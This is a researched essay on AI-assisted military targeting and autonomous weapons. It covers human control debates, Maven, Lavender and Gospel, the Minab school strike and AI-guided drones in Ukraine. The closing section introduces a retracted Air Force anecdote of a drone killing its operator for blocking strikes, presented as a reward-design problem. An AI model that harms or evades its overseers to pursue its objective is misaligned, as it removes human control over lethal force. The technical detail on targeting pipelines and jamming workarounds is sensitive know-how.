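The order in the valley would not be easy to carry out under Sari's reading of the law either. In both of his examples, people chose the categories of target. The commander in the valley chose none, so the software would also have to decide that a substation can be a lawful target. Sari's reading does not forbid this, but Sari considers it unrealistic for now to expect a deployed weapon to perform the entire selection process.

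The software would then have to weigh the harm to the hospital. Sari sees three ways to handle such a judgment. The weapon could refer the decision to a person, which takes time. It could make the judgment itself, which Sari and most other lawyers think current AI cannot do. Or it could call off the attack whenever civilians are at risk, which would rule out many of its missions.

### Three versions of the order

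Small changes to the commander's order bring out the disagreements between these accounts.

| Order | Directive 3000.09 | Article 36 | Tracking and tracing | Red Cross limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Destroy any radar of these types in the valley tonight." The software finds and strikes them. | Allowed if senior officials approve the weapon | Allowed only if the valley and the night are small enough to count as one attack | Allowed if the weapon would spare an ambulance beside a radar and somebody understands the weapon | Allowed if no civilians are there and an operator can stop it |
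| "Shut down the network." The software picks and strikes the targets. | Probably allowed if senior officials approve the weapon | Not allowed | Allowed if the software follows the commander's moral reasons and somebody understands it | Not allowed |
| "Shut down the network." The software picks the targets, and an operator has ten seconds to approve each one. | Allowed without senior review | Not allowed, because the operator knows too little | Same test as without the operator | Do not apply, because a person approves each strike |

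In the last version, the operator's approval exempts the weapon from the Pentagon's senior review and the ICRC's limits, yet ten seconds is hardly enough time to learn that the substation serves a hospital. The approval would not satisfy Article 36 or the Delft philosophers, because their tests depend on what people understand. That also makes their tests harder to enforce. An inspector can check whether a weapon needs approval or how large an area it searched, but would struggle to establish what an operator understood.

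### The case against the phrase

Critics complain that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be a rule. Sari reports that several governments have made the same complaint about the wording that replaced it in the UN draft, and warns that the new wording will remain "an empty shell" until states settle which tasks a machine may perform. Supporters can answer that the laws of war contain many vague terms. The drafters of the First Additional Protocol deliberately left "feasible" undefined so that armies could work out the details, which they have since done in manuals and training. But that took decades, and the supporters of human control do not yet agree on a case as simple as the valley, so governments could all endorse the phrase and still disagree about whether the order was acceptable.

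Other critics think existing law is enough. Commanders must obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions whatever weapon they use, and the law already forbids a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. But these rules do not settle how much of the work a commander may hand to a machine. Sari and the ICRC, for example, disagree about whether the same treaty article allows software to verify a target. An officer who wants to follow the law needs to know the answer before switching the weapon on.

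Military writers often object that control belongs to the whole chain of command, and that the debate gives too much weight to the person who presses the button. Ekelhof's study of NATO targeting supports them, since people there make most of the important choices long before anyone fires. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military website Grounded Curiosity, replies that earlier human input cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. Sari cites Danish and Norwegian military manuals that partly support this reply, as they require forces to keep checking a target until they attack it, even if it is on an approved target list.

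The objection works well for a missile flying to a building that analysts have studied for months, but it does not help the commander in the valley. An order for an effect leaves target development to the software, and target development is the phase in which NATO's staff would have asked what else the substation powered.

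## 2017–2026: Target lists made by software and approved by people

Target development can take analysts months, and since 2017 the US military has been building software to shorten it. The Pentagon approved Project Maven in April 2017, at first to analyze drone video by computer, because drones filmed far more than people could watch. Maven grew into a platform on which staff can find a target, choose a weapon, get approval and order the strike. Israel built its own tools and used them heavily in Gaza from October 2023. Both militaries say that people make the final decision, which makes these decision-support systems. How much those people still decide depends on how many targets they have to approve, how long they spend on each, and what they can find out in that time.

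### How Maven turns sensor data into a target

Project Maven trains AI models to recognise objects in images. Soldiers see those detections and act on them in the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir.

The first models were poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software so useless that they disconnected it. They later found some use for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom everyone watching the video had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

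CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes how the current platform works. A target passes through it roughly like this:

1. The platform collects satellite and drone images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
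2. AI models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
4. A user selects a target. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
5. The request goes to the chain of command. If a commander approves it, the software can send the order to the unit that will fire.
6. Staff watch the result through the same sensors and record the damage.

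People therefore take part in steps three, four and five, but they answer different questions at each. For example, an analyst who confirms a yellow box agrees that it contains a missile launcher. The officers who select and approve the target, with advice from a lawyer, must consider whether destroying the launcher would help and who lives nearby.

The analyst's check matters because the models make many mistakes. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, and an analyst working with the software may do better than either alone, but only if the analyst checks its output carefully.

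The military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, reports that Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify the targets.

### Twenty people doing the work of two thousand

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps claims that 20 people with Maven can do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. The corps developed the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which Probasco (2024) studied in *Building the Tech Coalition* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The corps's targeting cell performed as well as the one that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient targeting cell in American history.

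The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Nobody had to work out whether a target was a school, and no enemy tried to fool the sensors. The two numbers may also count different things, since the 20 covers only the people in the corps's cell, not staff at the 21 or more companies that built the software and updated it every 90 days. The gain is probably still very large, but an exercise cannot show whether the smaller team would make as few mistakes in a war.

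Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its first years, said that staff previously spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analysing it. Software that collects the data could give analysts much more time to think about each target, or it could let commanders demand more targets from the same analysts.

The Army has mostly talked about getting more targets. According to Probasco, its leaders hope that a unit will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets it rejects as well as those it chooses. No unit has been reported to reach that goal. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), an article for Bloomberg, Manson reported that a targeting officer said he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. This is only one officer's estimate, but it suggests that he used the time he saved to approve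 more targets, and that he spent 45 seconds on each instead of two minutes.

The corps also used Maven to help Ukraine from 2022. It sent the Ukrainians "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid suggesting that the United States was picking targets in a war with Russia. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The Ukrainians decided what to attack.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's systems comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. For *A mass assassination factory* (2023), he interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, all anonymous. For *Lavender* (2024), he interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used the systems.

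The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The Israeli military has confirmed that the system exists and says it helps analysts produce targets quickly, with a person checking each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in one day.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 men as suspected militants. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force often bombed him there.

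Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were right. Commanders then allowed officers to treat Lavender's list much like an order. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were not militants. Some of those wrongly listed were police officers or rescue workers whose phone use resembled a militant's. Others shared a name with a militant or had a phone that used to belong to one. The error rate depended on the score commanders set for being listed, and Abraham's sources said a lower score brought in more people with only loose ties to Hamas.

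One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, and reviewed dozens a day. He mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check would catch the error if the software had confused a militant with his wife, but not if it had picked out a policeman or a man carrying a phone linked to a militant.

The sources also said that in the first weeks, an officer could accept killing up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. For a battalion or brigade commander, the limit was sometimes above 100. People set these limits, not Lavender. A fixed limit works badly when the target list is unreliable. If the names that officers attacked were about as accurate as the sample, about one strike in ten killed a man's family for no military gain.

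The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people to attack. It said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful, and that officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

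The written rules may well have required all of that while officers under pressure did something else. Nobody outside the military has been able to check the 37,000 names, the 10 percent or the 20 seconds, and The Guardian's account of Lavender relied on the same six officers. There is better evidence for the allowances for civilian deaths. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero and only rarely 10 or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said it still followed the law. The Times also reported that Israel used up much of its prewar list of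 checked targets within days and turned to AI to find more, much as NATO had run out of prepared targets in Libya.

### Power targets

Abraham's first article describes what the Israeli military calls "power targets", which are high-rise apartment blocks and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. According to the military's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets.

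Several of Abraham's sources said the main purpose was to affect the population, because destroying a tower in the middle of a city would shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. This is effects-based planning of the kind Warden described, which depends on predicting how people will react. Nobody could calculate whether the people who had lived in a tower would blame Hamas or Israel. Nor could anyone calculate whether Hamas would give way if they blamed it, and it fought on for most of the next two years.

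Shocking civilians doesn't count as a military advantage, and attacks meant primarily to terrorise them are unlawful even if the building also has a military use. Israel says it attacks only military targets and that Hamas hides offices and equipment in civilian buildings, which Hamas has often done. But one of Abraham's sources said that almost every building in Gaza has some connection to Hamas, so anyone who wants to bomb a particular tower can find a reason.

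Automated target production could make the most difference here. Before such software, planners who wanted to destroy a tower for its effect on the public needed analysts to find a military link first, which limited how many towers they could hit. Software that searches phone records and property data for links to Hamas can find them much faster. The link then makes the target look lawful on paper, even when the purpose of the attack is its effect on the public. Abraham's reporting connects the Gospel to the large increase in the number of targets, but it does not establish how many of the 1,329 the software proposed.

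### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

Officials have confirmed part of what the software did. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said in March that Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a given target, and drew up options for the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

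Neither said that software had chosen the 1,000 targets. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), written in the war's first weeks, found it unclear exactly how the military was using Maven. Many of the first targets were fixed sites such as bases. Former military leaders told Semafor that Central Command has compiled a list of such sites over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). So the speed of the first day was probably due in large part to years of earlier work by people, with software helping to match weapons to targets and issue the orders.

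Accounts of what Claude did differ more. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, powered Maven's language tools at the start of the war. The Washington Post reported that AI tools were helping to pick targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps the operator work with Maven's other parts but does not itself recommend targets. Some of those parts are older than any language model. Albergotti's sources said that Claude scans and summarises documents. A former Maven official told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

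These descriptions overlap because a summary that leaves out a report about civilians can determine what a commander approves, even if the model never names a target. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was moving its classified work to other companies' models after a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use.

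### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a walled compound in Minab, in southern Iran. The compound contained a primary school and a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Teachers had just asked parents by phone to collect their children because bombs were falling on Tehran. Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children.

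The building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. In the Defense Intelligence Agency's records, it was still part of the base.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) quotes an official who said an American analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but the information did not reach the people who developed targets. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee, said the military's list of protected sites was known to be out of date. His office had been updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

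CNN then published an article, carried by KEYT, in which sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, adds that the warnings appeared in the platform where staff developed targets.

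The US military's preliminary investigation found that an American strike had hit the school, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us," and added that he had not read the report. The Pentagon had still not published the full findings on 13 July, when members of Congress demanded them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A letter to Hegseth dated 24 July, published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), includes a question about how the school came to be on lists of verified targets drawn up before the war.

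None of the officials quoted in these reports says that Maven or Claude proposed the school. They say that people put the building on a list and failed to correct the records. Critics had blamed AI within days, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth how the military had used it. The officials' accounts are better evidence than those early suspicions, but the sources are anonymous, and military officials and technology companies both have reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

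*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI may not have created the bad intelligence but turned it into strikes faster than anyone could verify it. Defense One takes a similar view, and CNN's report that commanders rushed to provide targets gives it some support. But the commanders chose to hurry, and a headquarters determined to do so could have skipped the same warnings with paper files. To show that the software made the difference, investigators would have to establish that the military could not have attacked so many targets that day without it, and that with fewer targets it would have had time to check this one.

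Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images, and even an internet search would have found the school. Human reviewers normally recheck a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for such a comparison, though it is unclear whether anyone did in Minab. But software given only the old records would have made the same mistake. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had a warning and went ahead, so better detection would not have been enough.

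### How long a person looks

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how much time people had for each target.

| Case | Reported figure | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli officer using Lavender | About 20 seconds a name | 20 seconds |
| US targeting officer without Maven | 30 targets an hour | 2 minutes |
| The same officer with Maven | 80 targets an hour | 45 seconds |
| US Army goal | 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds for one person, or 72 seconds of work if 20 people share the targets |
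| Targets passed to Ukraine on the busiest day | 267 in a day | One every 5 minutes 24 seconds |
| First day of the Iran war | More than 1,000 in 24 hours | At most one every 86 seconds |

Only the 20-second figure is a direct report of how long someone looked at a target. The figures for Ukraine and Iran are average times between targets. Many people worked on those targets at once, and staff had studied some of the Iranian ones for years, so each target may have received hours of attention. But if one commander had approved all 1,000 on the first day, without sleeping, he or she would have had less than a minute and a half for each on average.

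One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list would have needed about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to check them all. With 30 officers, the Israeli military could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same five weeks. That is a small number of people for an air campaign of that size, so a shortage of staff does not fully explain the short checks. Commanders wanted targets sooner, or did not think longer checks were worthwhile.

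A quick approval can still be a decision. If analysts have studied an air defence radar for months and checked it again that morning, a commander may need only a few seconds to agree. The commander relies on the analysts' work and can refuse if something has changed. An officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds has no such work to rely on, because software produced the name and the officer checks only the target's sex. One such officer said that he added nothing as a human apart from a "stamp of approval".

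A minimum reviewing time would have helped in Gaza but not in Minab, where people had years to notice the school and at least one analyst did. The commanders who approved the Minab strike needed to see that analyst's finding more than they needed extra time to review the old record. Article 36's demand that the people who carry out an attack know what is in the target area would have covered both cases.

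Militaries could test whether approval is a real decision by recording how often officers reject targets and why. An officer who approves thousands of targets without rejecting any either has nearly perfect software or is not checking. Militaries could also add a few targets they know are wrong and count how many the officers approve. Manson describes an American officer rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." His speed alone does not show that he was careless, but adding wrong targets would show whether he was checking.

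General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, told Manson that "all this stuff will become automated". If officers approve nearly every target the software proposes, their commanders will struggle to justify keeping the approval step.

### Efficiency and effectiveness

Striking more targets might not win a war, even if every target were lawful and carefully checked. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) use the military historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, which means using less time and labour, and effectiveness, which means achieving the aim of the war. They argue that Western militaries have confused the two for decades, and that faster targeting makes the confusion worse.

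Sensors record what an enemy does, such as driving a truck or switching on a radio, but not why the enemy fights. Software turns these records into targets. A military that knows its enemy mainly through this data will always find more targets, because there will always be more trucks and radios. It may mistake the growing list for progress. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde compare this to a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours slow.

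In the Vietnam War, American forces scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to direct attacks on North Vietnamese supplies. This had at best mild success, because people on the ground easily fooled the sensors. Air strikes aimed at senior Iraqi leaders in 2003 failed to kill them and killed more than 100 civilians. Years of targeted strikes in Afghanistan did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country.

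These cases show that efficient targeting is not enough to win, but not that it does harm or that slower targeting would have done better. The Taliban had shelter in Pakistan and faced a weak Afghan government, and no targeting process could have changed either. A commander with a sound plan would still prefer to carry it out quickly.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for CSET in July 2026, report that the plan telling every aircraft in an air campaign what to do takes 72 hours to prepare, and that staff coordinate much of it with spreadsheets and slides. The commander may want to hit different targets by the time the aircraft take off, but changing dozens of them late means reworking crews, weapons and refuelling for the whole force. Delivery companies solve similar scheduling problems every day, and software could schedule the aircraft in minutes and leave staff to review the result.

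They also expect a single shared database to reduce mistakes. Without one, aircraft may bomb a building that one headquarters has moved from the target list to the list of protected sites, because another headquarters is still working from an old spreadsheet. The failure in Minab was similar in that one analyst's discovery never reached the people who needed it, but Central Command had already been using Maven for years. A shared platform can prevent such mistakes only if somebody enters the correction and the people approving strikes act on it.

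The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly address different parts of planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco deal with scheduling, supplies and paperwork, where it is easy to check whether the software has worked. Their study excludes the choice of a campaign's objectives, and they doubt that software can reliably match weapons to targets without experienced planners. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde focus on the choice of objectives and whether hitting the targets will achieve them. Defense One makes the same criticism of the war on Iran, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who saw "operational excellence" but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. The fighting continued long after the first day's 1,000 strikes, and the Strait of Hormuz became a major battlefield.

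They do differ over what militaries will do with the time saved. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that staff could respond faster or spend longer reviewing plans and comparing alternatives. They also warn that people may think less critically, accept the machine's answer (automation bias), or assume it has already cross-checked everything, and that leaders may cut the staff and time still needed for human judgement. They conclude that the effect on civilians will depend largely on how well leaders introduce the systems and oversee their use.

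The number of users has grown much faster than the oversight. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a GAO audit of the Pentagon office in charge since 2022 of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. The audit found that the office had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, the month the Iran war began.

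## 2020–2026: Weapons that find and strike targets on their own

Maven proposes targets, and a person approves each strike. Other weapons have attacked without that approval for decades. Since about 2020, reports have described drones that use trained AI models to choose what they hit. These reports are hard to check because a drone that picks its own target looks like one flown by a remote pilot.

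### Why the older weapons drew little objection

The American advocacy group ARI calls weapons that can attack, under defined conditions, without a person firing each shot "a half-century-old reality". Its examples include the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and the radar-hunting Harpy.

Few people objected to these weapons, mainly because they attack things that civilians do not have. Phalanx fires at missiles flying towards a ship. The Harpy circles for up to nine hours and dives at any air defence radar it detects. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that a child in the street does not carry a powerful radar in a backpack. Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the article.

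The older software is also easier to understand. ARI explains that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a system fired. A trained model has no such rules, and its accuracy can drop without warning in conditions unlike its training data. For example, ARI says a model trained on aerial images of Houston would do worse over Germany or Russia. Fixed rules don't prevent every mistake, though, and Patriot systems attacked friendly aircraft in 2003.

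The case for the Harpy is weaker than the case for Phalanx. A ship's crew stays beside its gun and can see what is around the ship, but the Harpy may attack hours after launch, and a radar signal doesn't show who lives nearby. In 2021 the Red Cross told the UN talks that armed forces wanted to use autonomous weapons against more kinds of target, over larger areas and in cities, where this problem would be much worse.

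### What the UN panel reported from Libya

In March 2020 Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that armed drones, "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

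Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) described this as probably the first known use of a machine-learning-based autonomous weapon to kill, if confirmed. But the panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or chosen its own target. Its sentence also covers piloted drones and does not specify which weapons hit which targets. A weapon that can attack without a radio link may still use one. Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". Kallenborn thought the report heavily implied that it was.

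In the panel's text, a line about "significant casualties" follows a sentence about Russian-made Pantsir air defence systems and appears to refer to those, though The Verge took it to refer to Haftar's soldiers. Government forces were firing howitzers and rockets in the same offensive, so even a confirmed death would be hard to attribute to one weapon.

The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so it mattered that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya, not how its operators had set it. The report also lists a Harpy among the weapons sent there. The Harpy certainly selects its own targets, yet headlines focused on the Kargu-2, probably because its manufacturer advertises it for use against people as well as vehicles.

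### How jamming moved target recognition onto the drone

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video sent over a radio link. Jammers drown out that link with radio noise, which makes the drone miss or crash. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent.

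To get around jamming, armies can replace a drone's radio link with a long fibre-optic cable or let software on the drone finish the attack. The software was unreliable at first. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Russian and Ukrainian armies had so much trouble with software-guided drones in 2024 and early 2025 that they concentrated on fibre-optic ones. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground.

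According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war in Ukraine, small Ukrainian quadcopters began to use AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

In most of these drones, a pilot flies towards the target and selects it on the screen. Only then does the software take over, tracking the target in the camera image and steering towards it, even if the link to the pilot fails. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes this as covering the last several hundred metres. Some longer-range drones also navigate without satellites by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored images, as *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) explains.

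Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions because a person has still chosen the particular vehicle or position it strikes. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy".

LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview about drone autonomy, mentions the Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The drone can fly with or without a pilot, and its software can pick out one target within a base.

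ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a drone that needs its operator is useless without a link. But losing the link also means nobody can call off the attack if a bus drives up. That risk lasts only for the final seconds of the flight when a pilot has already chosen the target, but much longer when the drone must search for one by itself.

Neither army publishes complete figures, so outsiders cannot say how much the software has raised hit rates or how many drones carry it. But according to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, dozens of companies are working on similar guidance for Ukraine's interceptor drones, which shoot down other drones. These interceptors raise fewer legal problems, for the same reason that Phalanx does.

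### Attacks in which the drone chose

In June 2026 a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed to New Scientist that its drones had killed Russian soldiers without human control in a test two years earlier. In the account summarised by Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* adds that the drones destroyed a truck.

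If one drone hit each of the three targets, three in ten drones found a target, which is at the bottom of the range for piloted drones under jamming. But one test with ten drones is weak evidence about reliability. The evidence also comes from a company with a product to sell, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still included the qualifier "if confirmed" two months later.

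An instruction to attack everything in an area leaves the software very little to decide. It is suitable only where everyone present is a lawful target, and that is not quite true even at the front, because the law protects wounded or surrendering soldiers.

There is more physical evidence for the other case. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Kramer investigated the attack for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was flying the drone. It was one of about six flying together, all of which had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

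A missing antenna shows only that no pilot was steering the drone by radio. It might have been flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The computer's unencrypted memory is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials say it held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the public evidence for the code is only the officials' account. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and its officials have reason to publicise the attack, although they also showed reporters more hardware than anyone produced for the Libyan case.

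The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software, which developers had trained to recognise propane tanks, was to choose the final target. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building.

The drone was therefore "guided entirely by AI" in flight, but a person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and that choice put the three victims in danger. A petrol station is a lawful target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action, which software that recognises propane tanks cannot check. A pilot with the same orders might well have killed the victims too, but with this drone, no one could have seen people at the station and turned it away.

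Reports differ on how common such attacks are. Three days before the deaths, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) reported a claim by a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in the city on a mass scale. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing them there since May, and Ukrainian forces are testing drones that select targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported activists' view that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not rolled out widely (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Both accounts can be right, because several waves of drones are a lot for one city but few in a war in which both sides use drones every day along the whole front.

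### Recognising an object and choosing an effect

With every weapon used so far, people narrow down the possible targets before the software takes over, though they leave the software much more choice with some weapons than with others.

| Weapon | What people choose | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | When to switch the gun to automatic | Which incoming object to shoot |
| Harpy | The search area and the types of radar | Which radar to hit |
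| Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine | The particular target | How to steer the last stretch |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | The petrol station, and propane tanks as the kind of target | Which tank to hit |
| Ukrainian test near Bakhmut | The stretch of front | Which of the things it finds there to hit, and when |
| A machine that seeks effects | The effect | Which objects matter, which to strike, in what order, and whether it has worked |

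Developers train a recognition model on labelled images until it classifies objects correctly, and guidance software then steers the drone into the object. A strike succeeds if it hits something of the right class. Even if an air defence network can work without four of its five radars, a drone trained to recognise radars will dive at the first one it finds. Somebody presumably picked propane tanks as targets because they burn, so a person reasoned about the effects and gave the software only the resulting choice.

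A machine that chose targets for their effects would still face technical problems. A drone's own sensors cannot show how the enemy's network fits together, and the jamming that makes onboard software useful also stops new intelligence from reaching the drone. The analysis would therefore have to happen at headquarters before launch. An attack drone destroys itself, so another sensor would have to check whether the attack had worked. The machine would also have to estimate harm to civilians, and these reports do not describe any drone doing that.

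Target recognition will probably keep improving. A program at headquarters could already use a model of an air defence network to rank the network's parts as targets. Even Mattis accepted effects-based planning against closed systems like this.

The remaining steps are matters of policy. An army could send a program's target list straight to drones that attack without approval. Maven can already send out the order once a commander agrees, so removing that approval would require new rules more than new technology. Commanders also decide whether drones may attack people, how large an area they may search and whether anyone can call them back. The Molniya's designers ruled out recalling it when they left out the antenna.

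Valle (2026) suggests in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, that full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable militarily. A drone that attacks whatever it finds can hit its own side's trucks, so even commanders who care little about the law have a reason to keep control. That reason becomes weaker as target recognition improves.

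## 2023–2026: When human approval stands in the way of the machine's objective

In a talk in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a drone that killed its operator for forbidding strikes. The events never happened, with a real drone or in a simulation, but the story illustrates a real design problem. A machine that earns points by destroying targets earns fewer points when a person refuses a strike.

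### What Hamilton said and took back

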